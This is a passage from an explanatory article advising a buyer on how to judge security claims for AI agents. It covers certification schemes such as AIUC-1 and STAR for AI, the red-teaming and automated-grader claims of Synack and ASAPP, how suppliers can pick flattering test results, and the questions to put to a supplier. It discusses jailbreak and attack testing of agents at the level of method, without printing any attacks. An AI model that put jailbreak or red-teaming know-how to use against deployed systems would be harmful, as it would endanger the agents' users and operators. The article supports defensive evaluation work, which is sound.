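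| **STAR for AI, Level 1** | Answers to a questionnaire | The supplier, with optional scoring by software | No outside audit | No |
| **STAR for AI, Level 2** | CSA's list of AI controls | An independent assessor | Depends on the audit it extends | Where applicable |

None of these covers what the shop does after the purchase. If the engineer connects the agent to the shop's refund software, she creates a system that the supplier's assessors have never seen. AIUC says that a provider's certificates don't show that a particular deployment is properly configured, so she still has to test that connection.

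### Two sales claims

Some suppliers advertise their testing method instead of a certificate. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* ranks Synack first among eight tools and services and describes it as the only one with human validation. The company's software attacks the customer's system, and its researchers confirm every exploitable finding before the customer sees it. Synack says this produces few false positives and that people also find vulnerabilities that automated tools miss.

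Those are separate claims. To support the first, Synack could publish the number of alerts its software raised, the number its researchers rejected, and the share of the rest that someone else confirmed in a blind recheck. The article includes none of these figures.

For the second claim, Synack cites a Stanford study, the university network test by Lin and colleagues, in which the best autonomous agent missed a critical flaw that 80% of human testers caught. Synack leaves out that the same agent finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A fairer test of Synack's service would be to plant flaws in several AI agents, then compare the software alone with the software plus researchers on the same budget. This would show how many extra flaws the researchers found, and at what cost.

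ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, makes nearly the opposite claim. It tests its own agents with Promptfoo and tracks the attack success rate after each model update. According to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, ASAPP uses automated graders to minimise human bias and calls the results "audit-ready".

People make mistakes that a grader might avoid, as FAR.AI's relabelling showed. But a grader can also be biased, and it repeats that bias across the whole scan. Davis and colleagues' results show how much a reported success rate can depend on the judge model. Someone at ASAPP also has to describe each agent's purpose to the grader, so human judgement still affects the verdicts.

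ASAPP could support its claim by having several people label a random sample of its agents' responses blind, including unflagged ones, and settle their disagreements. It could then compare the grader's errors with those of each person. The kind of error matters as well as the number, because a grader that tends to score successful attacks as failed makes the product look safer than it is.

"Audit-ready" is harder to test because ASAPP doesn't name an audit. It aligns its results with OWASP's list of ten leading risks and NIST's risk management framework. Zeltser points out that the NIST framework has no direct certification path, and putting a result in an OWASP category doesn't make the verdict correct. To recalculate the rate, an auditor would need the attacks, the full logs, the grader's version and its error rates. Until an outsider has checked those records, buyers have to rely on ASAPP's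 word, though its security chief says they need more than a vendor's word.

### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

In all of these arrangements, the supplier usually pays for the assessment and has considerable influence over what it covers. Zeltser writes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to have certified and with which tools and data. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, though Sigman works for Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits. A buyer should check that the certified agent is the one on offer, because a supplier could get a simple question-answering agent certified and sell one that pays refunds.

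The supplier can also choose which results to show. Suppose a week of testing has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw in the supplier's agent. If the supplier commissions three independent week-long tests, there is a 66% chance that at least one finds no serious flaw (1 − 0.7³). The supplier can then send customers only the letter from that test, even though every statement in it is true.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Sigman says it also helps suppliers fix gaps before testing them. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC an incentive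 to test well, but only for failures that lead to insured losses. If a customer's address leaks, the harm may never become an insurance claim.

Accreditation offers some protection against careless assessors. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on outside accreditation bodies, while AIUC itself accredits the auditors for its standard, AIUC-1. One of those auditors is Schellman, whose chief executive asked who audits the auditors under the White House accord. Accountants review one another's SOC 2 work, and CertPro reports that the AICPA planned to increase its oversight of those reviews from June 2026. Journal of Accountancy had reported accountants' warnings that promises of "fast and easy" SOC services threatened quality and objectivity.

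Accreditation to audit a management system doesn't show that a firm can break into an AI agent. A customer would learn more from the testers' record on similar agents, or from the share of planted flaws they found.

### Confidential reports and outside researchers

Suppliers have a good reason not to publish a full report, because it contains working attacks. Even after a supplier repairs one agent, the same attack may work on another product built on the same model. An attacker could also use a list of untested features to decide where to look. AIUC-1 calls for suppliers to limit the public release of technical details, including system configurations and performance metrics.

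But this is only an argument against publishing the report. A supplier can remove the working attacks and still share the dates, scope, number of attempts, error rates and unresolved findings with a customer under a confidentiality agreement. If even that is too sensitive, the engineer could read the report on a video call without keeping a copy. She should be more suspicious if a supplier refuses to give the test dates, because they are of little use to an attacker.

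Outside researchers can provide evidence that the supplier didn't pay for or choose. Many will hesitate to test a system if the supplier might sue them or close their accounts, so some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Those rules could limit researchers to test accounts, forbid them to keep real customers' data, and require them to give the supplier time to repair a flaw before publishing it.

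An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, but the promise would not protect someone who stole data or demanded money. A bigger weakness is that the promise binds only the supplier. If the supplier's agent runs on another company's model, that company may still suspend a researcher for attempting jailbreaks. The buyer should also ask whether researchers may publish their findings after the repair, because a programme that forbids publication lets the supplier control what customers learn.

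### Questions for the supplier

The engineer can ask most of her questions in one email. If the supplier won't answer, she can ask for a trial account and permission to test the agent herself, or treat the certificates as evidence about the company and assume that nobody has tested the agent.

| Question | Mistake it guards against | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and with which tools and permissions? | Relying on a test of a different agent, or of the model alone | The exact model, settings and tools, matching the product on offer |
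| Who checked the alerts, and had they already seen the scanner's verdict? | Taking the dashboard's 2% as real failures, when they could all be false positives | The number of alerts confirmed and rejected, and whether reviewers worked blind |
| Did anyone check a random sample of unflagged responses? | Assuming that the scanner caught every successful attack | The sample size and result. For example, no successes in 300 responses would put the share missed below about 1% of unflagged responses |
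| What was out of scope? | Treating an untested feature as a safe one | A list that includes tools, file uploads and languages |
| How many different attacks did you try, and did people look for new ones? | Confusing many repeats of old attacks with a thorough search | The number of distinct attacks, and the testers' hours and experience |
| Which other tests did you commission in the past year? | Seeing only the most flattering result | A dated list, including unpublished tests and any that the supplier stopped early |
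| What has changed since the test? | Relying on an out-of-date result | Changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data or safeguards, and the latest retest for each |
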